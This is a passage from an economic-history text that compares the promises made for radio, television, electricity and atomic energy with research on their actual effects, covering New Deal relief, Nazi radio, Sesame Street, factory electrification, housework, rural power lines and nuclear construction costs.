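Natural experiments give firmer answers on some narrower points. Strömberg (1999), in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, began from the idea that an American politician who offered farm subsidies in the early 1920s would have gained few votes, because many farmers had no daily newspaper and would never have heard of the offer. Once farmers had radios, the same offer could win more votes.

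Strömberg tested this on the emergency relief programme of 1933 to 1935, which spent $3.6 billion and at its peak supported about 16 per cent of Americans. State governors divided the money among counties. Radio ownership ranged from 63 per cent of households in New Jersey to 5 per cent in Mississippi. He compared about 3,000 counties, allowing for income, unemployment, race, education and other differences. An increase of one percentage point in the share of households with a radio was associated with 0.62 per cent more relief spending. Most of that was a direct effect, and a small part came through turnout, which also rose with radio ownership. A county one standard deviation above the average in radio ownership received about 11 per cent more.

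Counties with more radios might have differed in some way that Strömberg did not measure. Wealth, the most obvious possibility, would have made the effect of radio look smaller, since richer counties owned more radios and received less relief. In the published version, *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004), he also used differences in reception caused by soil and woodland, and the effect remained large.

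This looks like a promise fulfilled, since better-informed voters got more from their government. But each governor had a limited sum to divide, so some of the gain to counties with radios was probably a loss to counties without them. Illiteracy put counties at a similar disadvantage, with each extra percentage point associated with about 2 per cent less relief. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, found a more general benefit. Cities with greater exposure to a 1935 radio talk by President Franklin Roosevelt on his new social policies spent more on durable goods afterwards.

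In Germany, the effect of radio depended on who controlled it. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with better and worse access to radio. While the elected governments of the Weimar Republic broadcast political news that favoured them, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his government took over the broadcasts, and radio won the Nazis votes in the campaign for that March's election. Once the Nazis had consolidated power, antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had long been strong, and fewer where it had been weak.

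The transmitters and most of the listeners were the same in February 1933 as in January, so the change in radio's effect is strong evidence against technological determinism. The result also contradicts the common belief that radio brought Hitler to power. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, a period in which radio, if anything, reduced their support.

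Radio could also be useful to a dictatorship that did not have to win votes. Gehlbach's *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union* reports that a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with roughly 40 per cent more arrests and a 20 per cent rise in the share of those arrested who were executed. The study relies on differences in how well the ground conducted radio waves, which were unrelated to local politics.

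Private ownership did not keep demagogues off the air either. Father Charles Coughlin, a priest from Michigan, bought time on American stations to attack Roosevelt and, later, Jews. In work described in a Cato Institute publication, the economist Tianyi Wang found lasting opposition to Roosevelt's New Deal in areas where a station had carried Coughlin's programme in 1936. Coughlin lost most of his stations after 1939, when the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code against selling time for controversial talks.

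### The warnings about propaganda

The telegraph's promoters said little about propaganda, and their best-known critic, Thoreau, worried about triviality instead. He wrote in *Walden* (1854) that Maine and Texas might have "nothing important to communicate", and that the first news through an Atlantic cable might be that a princess had whooping cough. He was right that faster news would include plenty of gossip, but he did not foresee coded orders for a massacre.

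Warnings about radio came early, and governments acted on them. In 1923 a British committee argued that radio, with its power over public opinion, should not become an unrestricted commercial monopoly, and the BBC was partly a response to that fear. In 1926 Luther Johnson, a congressman from Texas, warned that American politics would be largely at the mercy of whoever ran the stations. The next year Congress required any station that gave or sold time to one candidate to offer the same to the others.

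German governments had feared private and partisan control too, and kept broadcasting close to the state. In 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen brought it fully under government control, so when Hitler took power a few months later, he inherited a national propaganda system and only had to change the staff. State control was a reasonable precaution against a broadcaster becoming more powerful than the government, but it made things worse when the government itself was the danger.

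In 1936 diplomats at a League of Nations conference adopted a convention against broadcasts that incited war or spread false news likely to harm international understanding. Germany, Italy and Japan did not join.

### Television and voting

American television executives claimed that television would do a great deal for democracy. In 1960 Sig Mickelson, the president of CBS News, predicted an "infinite broadening of the democratic process." By then 87 per cent of American households had a set, and the average set was on for five and a half hours a day. Voter turnout fell sharply over the next fourteen years.

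In *Television and Voter Turnout*, Gentzkow (2006) used two interruptions in the spread of television to test whether it affected turnout. The government banned the construction of new stations during the Second World War, and from 1948 to 1952 the regulator stopped issuing licences while it dealt with interference between stations. As a result, some cities got television more than ten years before others. Signals from the early cities also reached small rural counties nearby, which Gentzkow could compare with similar counties further away.

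Gentzkow estimates that television reduced turnout in midterm congressional elections by 2 per cent for every decade after it arrived, which would explain half of the fall in midterm turnout since the 1950s. His estimate for presidential years would explain about a quarter of the fall in turnout, but it is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The likely reason is that people gave up better sources of political news. Newspaper reading and radio listening dropped sharply where television arrived. In a 1952 national survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates for Congress. Early television covered national politics and largely ignored local contests. The effect on turnout was also larger where one station's area included many congressional districts, because the station could give little time to each.

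Strömberg found that radio had raised voter turnout even though, like television, it was a new form of entertainment. Gentzkow suggests that radio differed because people could listen while reading a newspaper and because it carried more politics than television. If he is right, what broadcasts contained and what people stopped doing to make time for them mattered more than their ability to reach every home.

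Many critics of television feared that it would damage children's learning, and their prediction also failed. In a 2008 study, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used the same staggered arrival of stations and found that children who had television before they started school did no worse on later tests, and may have done slightly better.

### *Sesame Street*

*Sesame Street*, which began in November 1969, was an attempt to teach through television. Its creators wanted to reduce the gap between poor children and others before they started school, when only 19 per cent of four-year-olds attended a preschool. They arranged for outsiders to test the results.

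In the first trial, the Educational Testing Service encouraged randomly chosen families to watch. The trial failed because the programme was so popular that the other families watched too. In the second year, the researchers went to Winston-Salem and Los Angeles, where most poor households could not receive the programme, and gave randomly chosen families cable television or a signal converter. Their children gained 0.36 of a standard deviation on a vocabulary test compared with the rest, about an extra year of learning. The researchers had also encouraged these families to watch, and critics argued that the encouragement itself may have helped.

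Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, looked for effects of *Sesame Street* across the country. More than half of the stations carrying the programme used UHF channels, whose signals did not travel as far as those of other channels, and in 1969 only 54 per cent of households with a television had one that could receive UHF. About a third of Americans therefore lived where they could not get the programme. Kearney and Levine used census records to compare children young enough to benefit with older ones, in counties with good and bad reception.

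Children with good reception were more likely to be in the right school year for their age. The 2016 draft put the difference at 14 per cent. In the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney described the published result as a 16 per cent fall in the chance of being behind. If 20 children in 100 would otherwise have been behind, that would mean about three fewer. Boys gained the most. The estimates in the published paper, *Early Childhood Education by Television* (2019), were too imprecise to show whether there was any effect on the children's eventual education or adult earnings.

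*Sesame Street* cost very little per child, and officials at the time asked why the government should pay for Head Start, the federal preschool programme, if television could do as well. Kearney thinks replacing one with the other would be a mistake, since Head Start also provided medical and dental care and much else beyond letters and numbers. The Heckman Equation's *Lessons from Sesame Street* notes that the study measured access to the show and did not compare the show with a preschool.

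Regulators had helped to decide who could watch the programme. In 1952 the American regulator reserved 242 television channels for education, but about two-thirds of them were on UHF, which few sets could then receive. Congress required manufacturers to include UHF in new sets from 1964, but people replaced their televisions slowly. If the reserved channels had been ones that more sets could receive, or if Congress had acted earlier, the programme would have reached more of the poor children it was made for.

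### A university of the air

The promises came closest to being kept when people could use the information they received and nobody had a strong reason to mislead them. This was true of a merchant who learned the Liverpool price, a farmer who heard who was offering relief, and a four-year-old who learned to count. The Kaiser and the Tsar also received each other's messages within hours, but their aims were incompatible. Somebody also had to pay for the useful content. Cotton merchants could pay for their own telegrams, but preschool children could not pay for programs, and American commercial television had offered them mostly cartoons until foundations and the government funded something else.

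The old hope for a university of the air followed the same pattern. Harold Wilson revived the phrase in 1963 as leader of the British Labour Party, and as prime minister he backed the Open University, which received its charter in 1969. It required no previous qualifications, and about 24,000 people began its courses in January 1971. The BBC broadcast its lectures on television and radio, often at inconvenient hours. The university also provided tutors, summer schools and examinations, and students spent most of their study time on printed texts that came by post.

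## Electricity, 1880 to 1960

Promoters of electricity promised American farmers that cheap power would bring abundance, break up the big factory towns, end the drudgery of housework and keep young people on the land. But radio reached many farms before the power lines did, and farmers ran their sets on batteries.

Charles Steinmetz, an engineer at General Electric, predicted in 1923 that within a hundred years electricity would cut the working day to four hours and make every city spotless. The anarchist Peter Kropotkin had argued in *Fields, Factories and Workshops* (1899) that electric power would let small village workshops compete with large factories. In 1922 Henry Ford proposed a city seventy-five miles long, powered by a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, whose workers would also farm. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, wrote in 1925 that steam had weakened country life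 and the family, and that a well-regulated electricity network might restore both. Thomas Edison told *Good Housekeeping* in 1912 that the housewife of the future would be "rather a domestic engineer than a domestic laborer." According to a 1920 article in the *Ladies' Home Journal*, appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week.

Steinmetz predicted that by 2023 people would work no more than four hours a day. His forecast is the easiest to check because he gave a date and a number. In 2023, full-time American employees still worked about eight hours on a typical working day.

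### Why factories waited forty years

American factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, but productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. The economist Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, starting with how steam-powered factories worked. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, had used engineers' reports to reconstruct this.

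A single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. A broken shaft could stop a whole room.

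The first factory owners to adopt electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. Other owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. Unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor, seemed extravagant because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each machine's motor had to meet that machine's maximum demand, while a group's motor had to meet only the group's average demand, because the machines rarely all worked hard at once.

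Salesmen at first promised to cut coal bills by 20 to 60 per cent. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of the total. The larger benefit came from rearranging the factory. With unit drive, owners could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. F. B. Crocker, a professor of engineering, reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

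Engineers therefore understood the main benefit about twenty years before it appeared in national figures. David attributed the rest of the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). An owner with a working steam-era mill had already paid for it, so a new factory had to save enough to cover the whole cost of building it. Few architects or engineers had experience designing such factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that electricity from utilities became much cheaper, relative to other prices, only from about 1914 to 1917. Firms then built many new plants in the investment boom of the 1920s.

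The table combines Devine's figures with David and Wright's estimate of electricity's share in 1919. The two productivity columns are rebased so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for factory machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

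Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1 per cent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades before 1919, and then by more than 5 per cent a year until 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so an invention specific to one trade could not have caused the improvement.

Electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. David calculated that the growth in motor capacity inside factories accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth. That is a correlation, and the factories that installed motors were often introducing assembly lines and new management as well. David and Wright also point to the labour market, where war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices,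 were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade before. Higher wages gave employers a reason to reorganise, so they were partly a cause of the surge, and most of the increase came too early to be a result of it. Between 1919 and 1929 manufacturing output rose by 64 per cent while hours worked in manufacturing fell by 5 per cent.

Britain's experience supports the argument that electricity mattered, but also shows how much its effects depended on local institutions. Britain had many small electricity companies and little long-distance transmission until Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, which built most of a national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, having caught up quickly partly because Americans had already worked out the designs. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing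 rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, but the United States gained more. David and Wright suggest this was because expanding American high schools supplied workers who could keep learning new routines, while British apprenticeships declined and nothing adequate replaced them.

### The productivity J-curve

In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a general explanation for such delays, the productivity J-curve. A firm adopting a general-purpose technology has to spend time and money on new layouts, training and procedures. Statisticians count little of this spending as investment, so measured productivity first stalls or falls. It rises later, when the reorganised firm produces more.

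Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units a year. For two years, the owner takes ten workers off production to design and test a new layout. In the third year the ten return, and the new layout lets all 100 make 1,060 units.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the factory | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods made per year | 1,000 | 900 | 1,060 |
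| Measured output per worker | 10 | 9 | 10.6 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the first two years because it leaves out the better-organised factory that the ten workers are creating in place of 200 units of goods. From the third year, it overstates the gain in efficiency. If the owner could have earned 10 per cent a year by investing those 200 units elsewhere, 20 of the extra 60 units a year are an ordinary return on the earlier investment, and only 40 are a gain in efficiency. Figures that leave out the investment count all 60 as a gain from the technology.

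The J-curve plausibly explains what happened with electricity, but nobody recorded how much American factory owners spent on reorganisation, and productivity before 1919 grew slowly rather than falling. The idea is also easy to misuse, because a technology that will never repay its costs can look the same early on as one that will. David and Wright compared dynamos (electric generators) with computers to explain why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity. They warned that the comparison could show only that it was too early to be disappointed, not that a surge was coming.

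### Housework

Homes in towns got electricity faster than factories reorganised around it. About 5 per cent of American non-farm households had electricity in 1900 and 85 per cent in 1930. Appliances followed quickly. *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (Cowan, 1976) cites a 1929 survey of 100 Ford employees, in which 98 had electric irons at home and 49 had washing machines.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that these machines saved effort but hardly any time. In a later summary of the research, *Less Work For Mother?* (Invention & Technology), she reported that full-time housewives did fifty to sixty hours of housework a week both early in the century and about fifty years later. Laundry took an average of 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

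Cowan's main explanation is that people began to expect cleaner clothes and homes. Families changed their sheets and underwear more often, and men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so their whole shirts needed washing. By the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. With vacuum cleaners, people went from beating rugs twice a year to cleaning them every week, often in larger houses.

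Housewives also took over work that other people had done. The United States had roughly one domestic servant for every 11 households in 1910 and one for every 17 in 1920. General Electric advertised a vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid because it would not quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. In homes that had employed a maid, the wife now did the vacuuming. Washing machines likewise replaced laundresses and commercial laundries. Families who had never been able to afford help gained the most, because they could now live more cleanly than their parents could have.

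The early time studies were small and did not all define housework in the same way. In 2009 the economist Valerie Ramey combined the surviving time diaries into estimates for the whole population. Women of working age did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve hours less by 2005. Men did thirteen hours more in 2005 than in 1900, and the average for the whole population rose slightly.

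Ramey's figures are compatible with Cowan's, because Ramey's average covers all women while Cowan's 50 to 60 hours a week applies to full-time housewives. Cowan estimated about 35 hours for housewives with full-time jobs. If full-time housewives do 55 hours and employed women 35, the average falls from 50 hours to 45 when the share of women in jobs rises from a quarter to a half, even if neither group's hours change. Housework did not fall to the *Ladies' Home Journal*'s 18.5 hours when the appliances arrived. Most of the fall Ramey found came after 1965, when the basic machines were already common.

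The opposing view is that appliances freed women to take paid work. In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu built an economic model in which cheaper appliances explained more than half of the twentieth-century rise in married women's employment. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because most non-farm homes had electricity by 1930, but only 24.8 per cent of married women had or wanted paid work in 1950, compared with 50.1 per cent in 1980. Wages, schooling, contraception and employers' rules against hiring married women also changed over the period.

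Studies of particular places and decades give the liberation argument more support. Daniele Coen-Pirani, Alexis León and Steven Lugauer estimated in 2010 that appliances accounted for about 40 per cent of the rise in married women's employment during the 1960s. In rural South Africa, Taryn Dinkelman found in 2011 that women's employment rose by about nine percentage points within five years in communities that got electricity. This evidence fits Cowan's view that most women took jobs because they needed the money, and that machines made it physically possible to do a full day's paid work and then the housework.

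Some of the time that appliances saved went to children. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) cites work by co-author Joshua Lewis, which found that mothers with modern appliances spent the time they saved on other work at home, and that their children's health improved.

### Warnings about wires, smoke and monopoly

Edison gave one of the loudest early warnings about electricity. In 1889, while selling direct current, he wrote that his rivals' alternating current was "as unnecessary as dangerous" and that he would like to ban it. The danger was real. That October a lineman named John Feeks died on the wires above a Manhattan street in front of a lunchtime crowd, and the city soon began cutting down unsafe lines. But the hazard could be controlled without the ban Edison thought necessary. Insurance companies, which had to pay for electrical fires,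 supported equipment testing and common wiring rules, and a national code followed in 1897. Alternating current became the standard supply.

Electricity removed smoke from many homes and workshops, but much of it moved to coal-fired power stations, which Steinmetz had left out when he described a spotless city. Clay, Lewis and Severnini found that in the mid-twentieth-century United States, a new coal plant tended to reduce infant deaths where few homes had electricity, because the benefits of electricity outweighed the pollution. Where nearly every home was already connected, more coal power tended to increase infant deaths.

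Along with his promise of a revived countryside, Pinchot warned that Americans must control the electricity companies or be controlled by them. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled almost three-quarters of the private industry. They owned local utilities through layers of other companies and relied heavily on borrowed money. Samuel Insull's Chicago-based group collapsed that year, ruining many small investors. In 1935, ten years after Pinchot's warning, Congress passed a law to break up such structures.

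Industry did not return to the villages on any large scale either. Ford opened about twenty small plants in rural Michigan, but his River Rouge works near Detroit employed around 100,000 people in 1929. Electric motors made it practical to build enormous factories as well as small, remote ones. Ford's plan for Muscle Shoals failed when Senator George Norris, who wanted the dam to be publicly owned, led the opposition in Congress. The dam became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933.

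### Power lines to the farm

Fewer than 10 per cent of American farms had electricity in 1930. A trade magazine reported in 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but an average of three in the country, so each farm had to pay for about a third of a mile. In one trial, the utilities' trade association supervised the building of lines to 359 rural families and lost $8,000 on a $94,000 investment. Private companies concluded that farms would never use enough electricity to be profitable customers, but they probably underestimated demand. In an experiment at Red Wing, Minnesota, between 1923 and 1928, families used 50 per cent more electricity than the organisers had predicted, though they had received their appliances free.

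Franklin Roosevelt's government created two institutions that changed this. The Tennessee Valley Authority, or TVA, was a federal corporation that built dams to control floods, improve navigation and produce cheap power in one of the country's poorest regions. The Rural Electrification Administration, or REA, created in 1935, made low-interest loans for rural lines and for wiring farms. Most of its loans went to co-operatives that farmers formed. By 1955 the REA had paid for 1.4 million miles of line serving 4.8 million customers, or about 3.4 customers a mile, hardly more than the density private utilities had considered hopeless. Other federal agencies lent families money for wiring and appliances. Nearly all farms had electricity by 1960.

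Lewis and Severnini measured what farms gained from electricity by studying the opening of more than 600 large power stations between 1930 and 1960. Farms near a station were more likely to get a connection. Companies chose the sites for cheap fuel, water and access to cities. Rural demand is unlikely to have influenced the choice, because a typical station produced about ten times as much power as all its potential rural customers could have used. Lewis and Severnini could therefore compare rural counties where a new station opened nearby with similar counties where none did.

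In the short run, electricity raised the value of farmland and houses and increased farm employment, but it had little effect on local incomes or on other businesses. Lewis and Severnini estimate from the changes in property values that an average rural household would have given up 24 per cent of a year's income to get electricity. The benefits exceeded the cost of the lines even where there were fewer than four farms a mile. A private utility could still have lost money there, because it earned only what families paid for power, which could be much less than electric light and running water were worth to them.

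The long-run effects were larger. By 2000, counties that got electricity early had 15 per cent more people than similar counties that got it late. In remote areas, farming expanded and supported other local business. Near cities, electricity helped turn farmland into suburbs, and farm employment fell. Pinchot had hoped to preserve the countryside, but many of these counties grew by becoming suburban. Some of the growth must also have come from people who would otherwise have lived in another county. The country's farm population fell by about half between 1930 and 1960, as power lines spread.

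In a 2014 study of the TVA, Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti examined whether its region grew at other places' expense. They compared the region with areas where politicians had proposed similar authorities but Congress never approved them. The TVA increased farm employment, but that gain disappeared after the federal subsidies ended. Manufacturing employment kept growing for decades, and because factories paid more than farms, average incomes rose. Kline and Moretti estimate that the dams, roads and other investments raised national manufacturing productivity by enough to repay their cost. Factories also gained from being near other factories, but losses elsewhere in the country cancelled out this gain. Since the TVA built so much besides power lines, the study cannot isolate the effect of electricity.

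The TVA's reservoirs forced more than 15,000 families to move. Landowners received compensation, but tenant farmers, many of them Black, often got little or nothing. The agency also kept Black families out of Norris, the model town it built for workers on its first dam. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was protesting against such discrimination by 1934.

A randomised trial in western Kenya gave much weaker results. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered rural households connections to the grid at prices chosen by lottery. Nearly all accepted a free connection, but very few would pay the full price of about $400, and households valued electricity at well below the cost of supplying it. Auth reports in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact* that connected households were no better off in any economically important way 5 to 15 months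 later. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram's 2020 paper also found no meaningful gains in income, health or education over a somewhat longer period.

Auth argues that such studies stop too soon, and points to long-run growth in the United States. In the short run, local incomes hardly moved in either the United States or Kenya. But unlike Kenyan families, American families valued electricity highly from the start, as property prices showed. More time has not helped much in Rwanda. In *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues followed 41 communities for up to ten years after the grid reached them. Nearly half of the households were still unconnected, and electricity use was low and had not grown.

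Lewis and Severnini attribute part of the American gain to loans that let families buy appliances and equipment. An American farmer with a new connection could borrow to buy a water pump or a milking machine and sell the extra milk to a nearby city. Many of the Kenyan households could not get such loans and had an unreliable supply. They used their electricity mainly for lights, phones and televisions.

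## Atomic energy from 1945

Promoters of atomic energy expected it to change as much of life as electricity had, and more quickly. In 1945 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, told an American radio audience that reactors could soon generate power profitably. David Dietz, a newspaper science editor, wrote that motorists would drive for a year on a pellet the size of a vitamin pill, and that rain would never again stop a baseball game.

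Atomic energy ended up with only a few important uses, whereas it would have become a general-purpose technology if Dietz had been right. Reactors need thick, heavy shielding to stop their radiation, which rules out atomic cars and makes atomic aircraft very hard to design. The American government spent about $1 billion on atomic aircraft between 1946 and 1961, but none flew under atomic power. Submarines could carry the weight, and the first atomic one sailed in 1955. Doctors came to use radioactive materials in tens of millions of procedures a year. Reactors also generate electricity, but using uranium to generate it doesn't change what a factory owner can do with a motor. Anyone who studied only steam, electricity and computers would overestimate how often such promises come true.

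### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge of American atomic energy. On 16 September 1954 he told science writers in New York that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that he would make a few himself. He expected their children to have "electrical energy too cheap to meter", to know great famines only from history, to travel fast with little danger, and to live far longer.

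There is convincing evidence that Strauss's prediction was about fission, which splits heavy atoms and powers all commercial reactors. Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms. The AEC had a fusion project at the time, but it was secret, so he could not have named it. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the government historian Thomas Wellock reports finding nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion claim. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. When he revealed the fusion project in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. His hope of seeing the prediction come true gives it a rough deadline, and when he died in 1974, utilities were still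 metering atomic power.

Many people who built reactors or sold electricity had not expected atomic power to be cheap. In 1951 C. Guy Suits, General Electric's director of research, wrote that it would be expensive and would stay unattractive for a long time. Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, observed in 1953 that reactors were simple, small and cheap on paper but complicated, late and very expensive in practice. His power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 and produced electricity at about ten times the cost of coal power.

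The president of a Cleveland utility called Strauss's phrase "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. That objection still holds for the French programme, which cost about 1.6 trillion francs, of which fuel accounted for only 431 billion, according to figures in Grubler (2012), *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*. Free fuel would have left about three-quarters of the cost, not counting power lines.

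The Atlantic Council (2018) argued that much of the rest of Strauss's forecast had come true. Famines became rarer, air travel became faster and safer, and people live longer, but atomic energy contributed little to these changes.

### The dispute over construction costs

Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5 per cent in 1996, according to RenewEconomy, and had fallen to 9 per cent by 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Reactors generated a record amount of electricity in 2025, but only about 1.5 per cent more than the 2006 total in pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). In the early 1970s the AEC expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104 that year. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) forecast that solar and wind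 power would each overtake nuclear in 2026.

Slower growth in demand for electricity explains part of the shortfall, and construction costs explain much of the rest. Most earlier research on those costs covered only the United States and France. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected figures for 349 reactors in seven countries. They compared overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. American costs had soared, but costs in many other countries had risen much less, and South Korea's had fallen steadily. They concluded that nuclear technology had "no inherent cost escalation trend".

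Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that leaving out interest hides the cost of delay. At 8 per cent annual interest, a plant that costs $5 billion before interest, spent evenly over construction, comes to about $6.1 billion if it takes five years to build and $7.5 billion if it takes ten. They added that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs before interest appeared to fall after the early years, and that its figures came from the country's nuclear utility, without an independent audit. In the American Nuclear Society's *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, Lovering answered that financing differs too much between countries to compare without many assumptions, and that her team had openly shown rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan.

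Koomey and his colleagues are right that this record does not support a promise that reactors would keep getting cheaper. But the increase varied so much between countries that national choices must explain much of it. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that between the 1960s and the 2000s costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed fairly stable. Part of China's saving came from replacing imported parts with cheaper domestic ones, which a country that already makes its own parts cannot do.

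South Korea's construction costs were low, but in 2013 the government announced that prosecutors had indicted 100 people over forged safety documents, including a former head of the nuclear utility. Investigators had found forgeries in about 1 per cent of the test documents they checked, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. The regulator halted reactors until workers had replaced suspect cables. Eco-Business' *Stung by scandal, South Korea weighs up cost of curbing nuclear power* reported that politicians put the utility's losses at nearly $2.8 billion, much of it from lost sales and replacement power, which construction figures don't include.

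### Regulation, standard designs and management

Grubler's estimates show that reactor costs rose in France even though the country had almost everything that reactor builders say they need. The state utility, EDF, ordered reactors in batches based on a proven American design and managed construction itself, under stable rules and with little effective opposition. French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 for a large American sample.

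| French reactor series | Number built | Average months to build | Cost per kilowatt (thousands of 1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 (American design) | 6 | 63 | 4.9 |
| CP1 | 18 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 10 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 (larger American design) | 8 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P'4 (with French changes) | 12 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 (new French design) | 4 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

Grubler mainly blames the design changes for the rising costs. EDF wanted bigger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the state research agency wanted a French design. He thinks safety improvements added little to them. His estimates also show costs rising across the first three series, which were nearly identical, but he had to infer the cost of each reactor from annual spending. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used official accounts published in 2012. They concluded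 that earlier studies had overestimated the rise, and that EDF did learn to build the same type of reactor more cheaply.

Experience with a standard reactor design seems to lower construction costs only when the same firm manages each project. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013) found this pattern when they compared French and American reactors in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*. American utilities hired many different firms. Strauss had wanted private companies to lead, and in 1956 he said an all-out reactor-building programme to beat the Soviet Union would be foolish, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied four standard American designs in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. Costs rose within all four designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

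Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and other indirect costs accounted for 72 per cent of the cost increase for one common American design between 1976 and 1987. Interviews with workers at the time suggested that they were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because managers had not provided tools and materials or had sent several crews to the same place.

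To estimate the effect of regulation, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors slowing construction, roughly another 30 per cent to redesign, and the rest to builders' worsening performance. Regulation's true share is probably higher than 30 per cent, because safety rules also prompted some of the redesign and some of the rework that demoralised crews. The result also may not hold for a whole plant, since building the shell accounted for only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's cost in the 1970s and 1980s.

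American nuclear power was in trouble before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which many Americans blame for its decline. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, dates the change from falling to rising costs to the late 1960s and 1970s, and Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before the accident. The accident did badly affect reactors then under construction, some of which took 13 to 17 years to finish, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*.

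### Accidents, coal and waste

As early as 1957, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory told the AEC that the worst reactor accident they could imagine might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage, about $80 billion in today's money. Insurers would not cover that much, so Congress limited the industry's liability that year.

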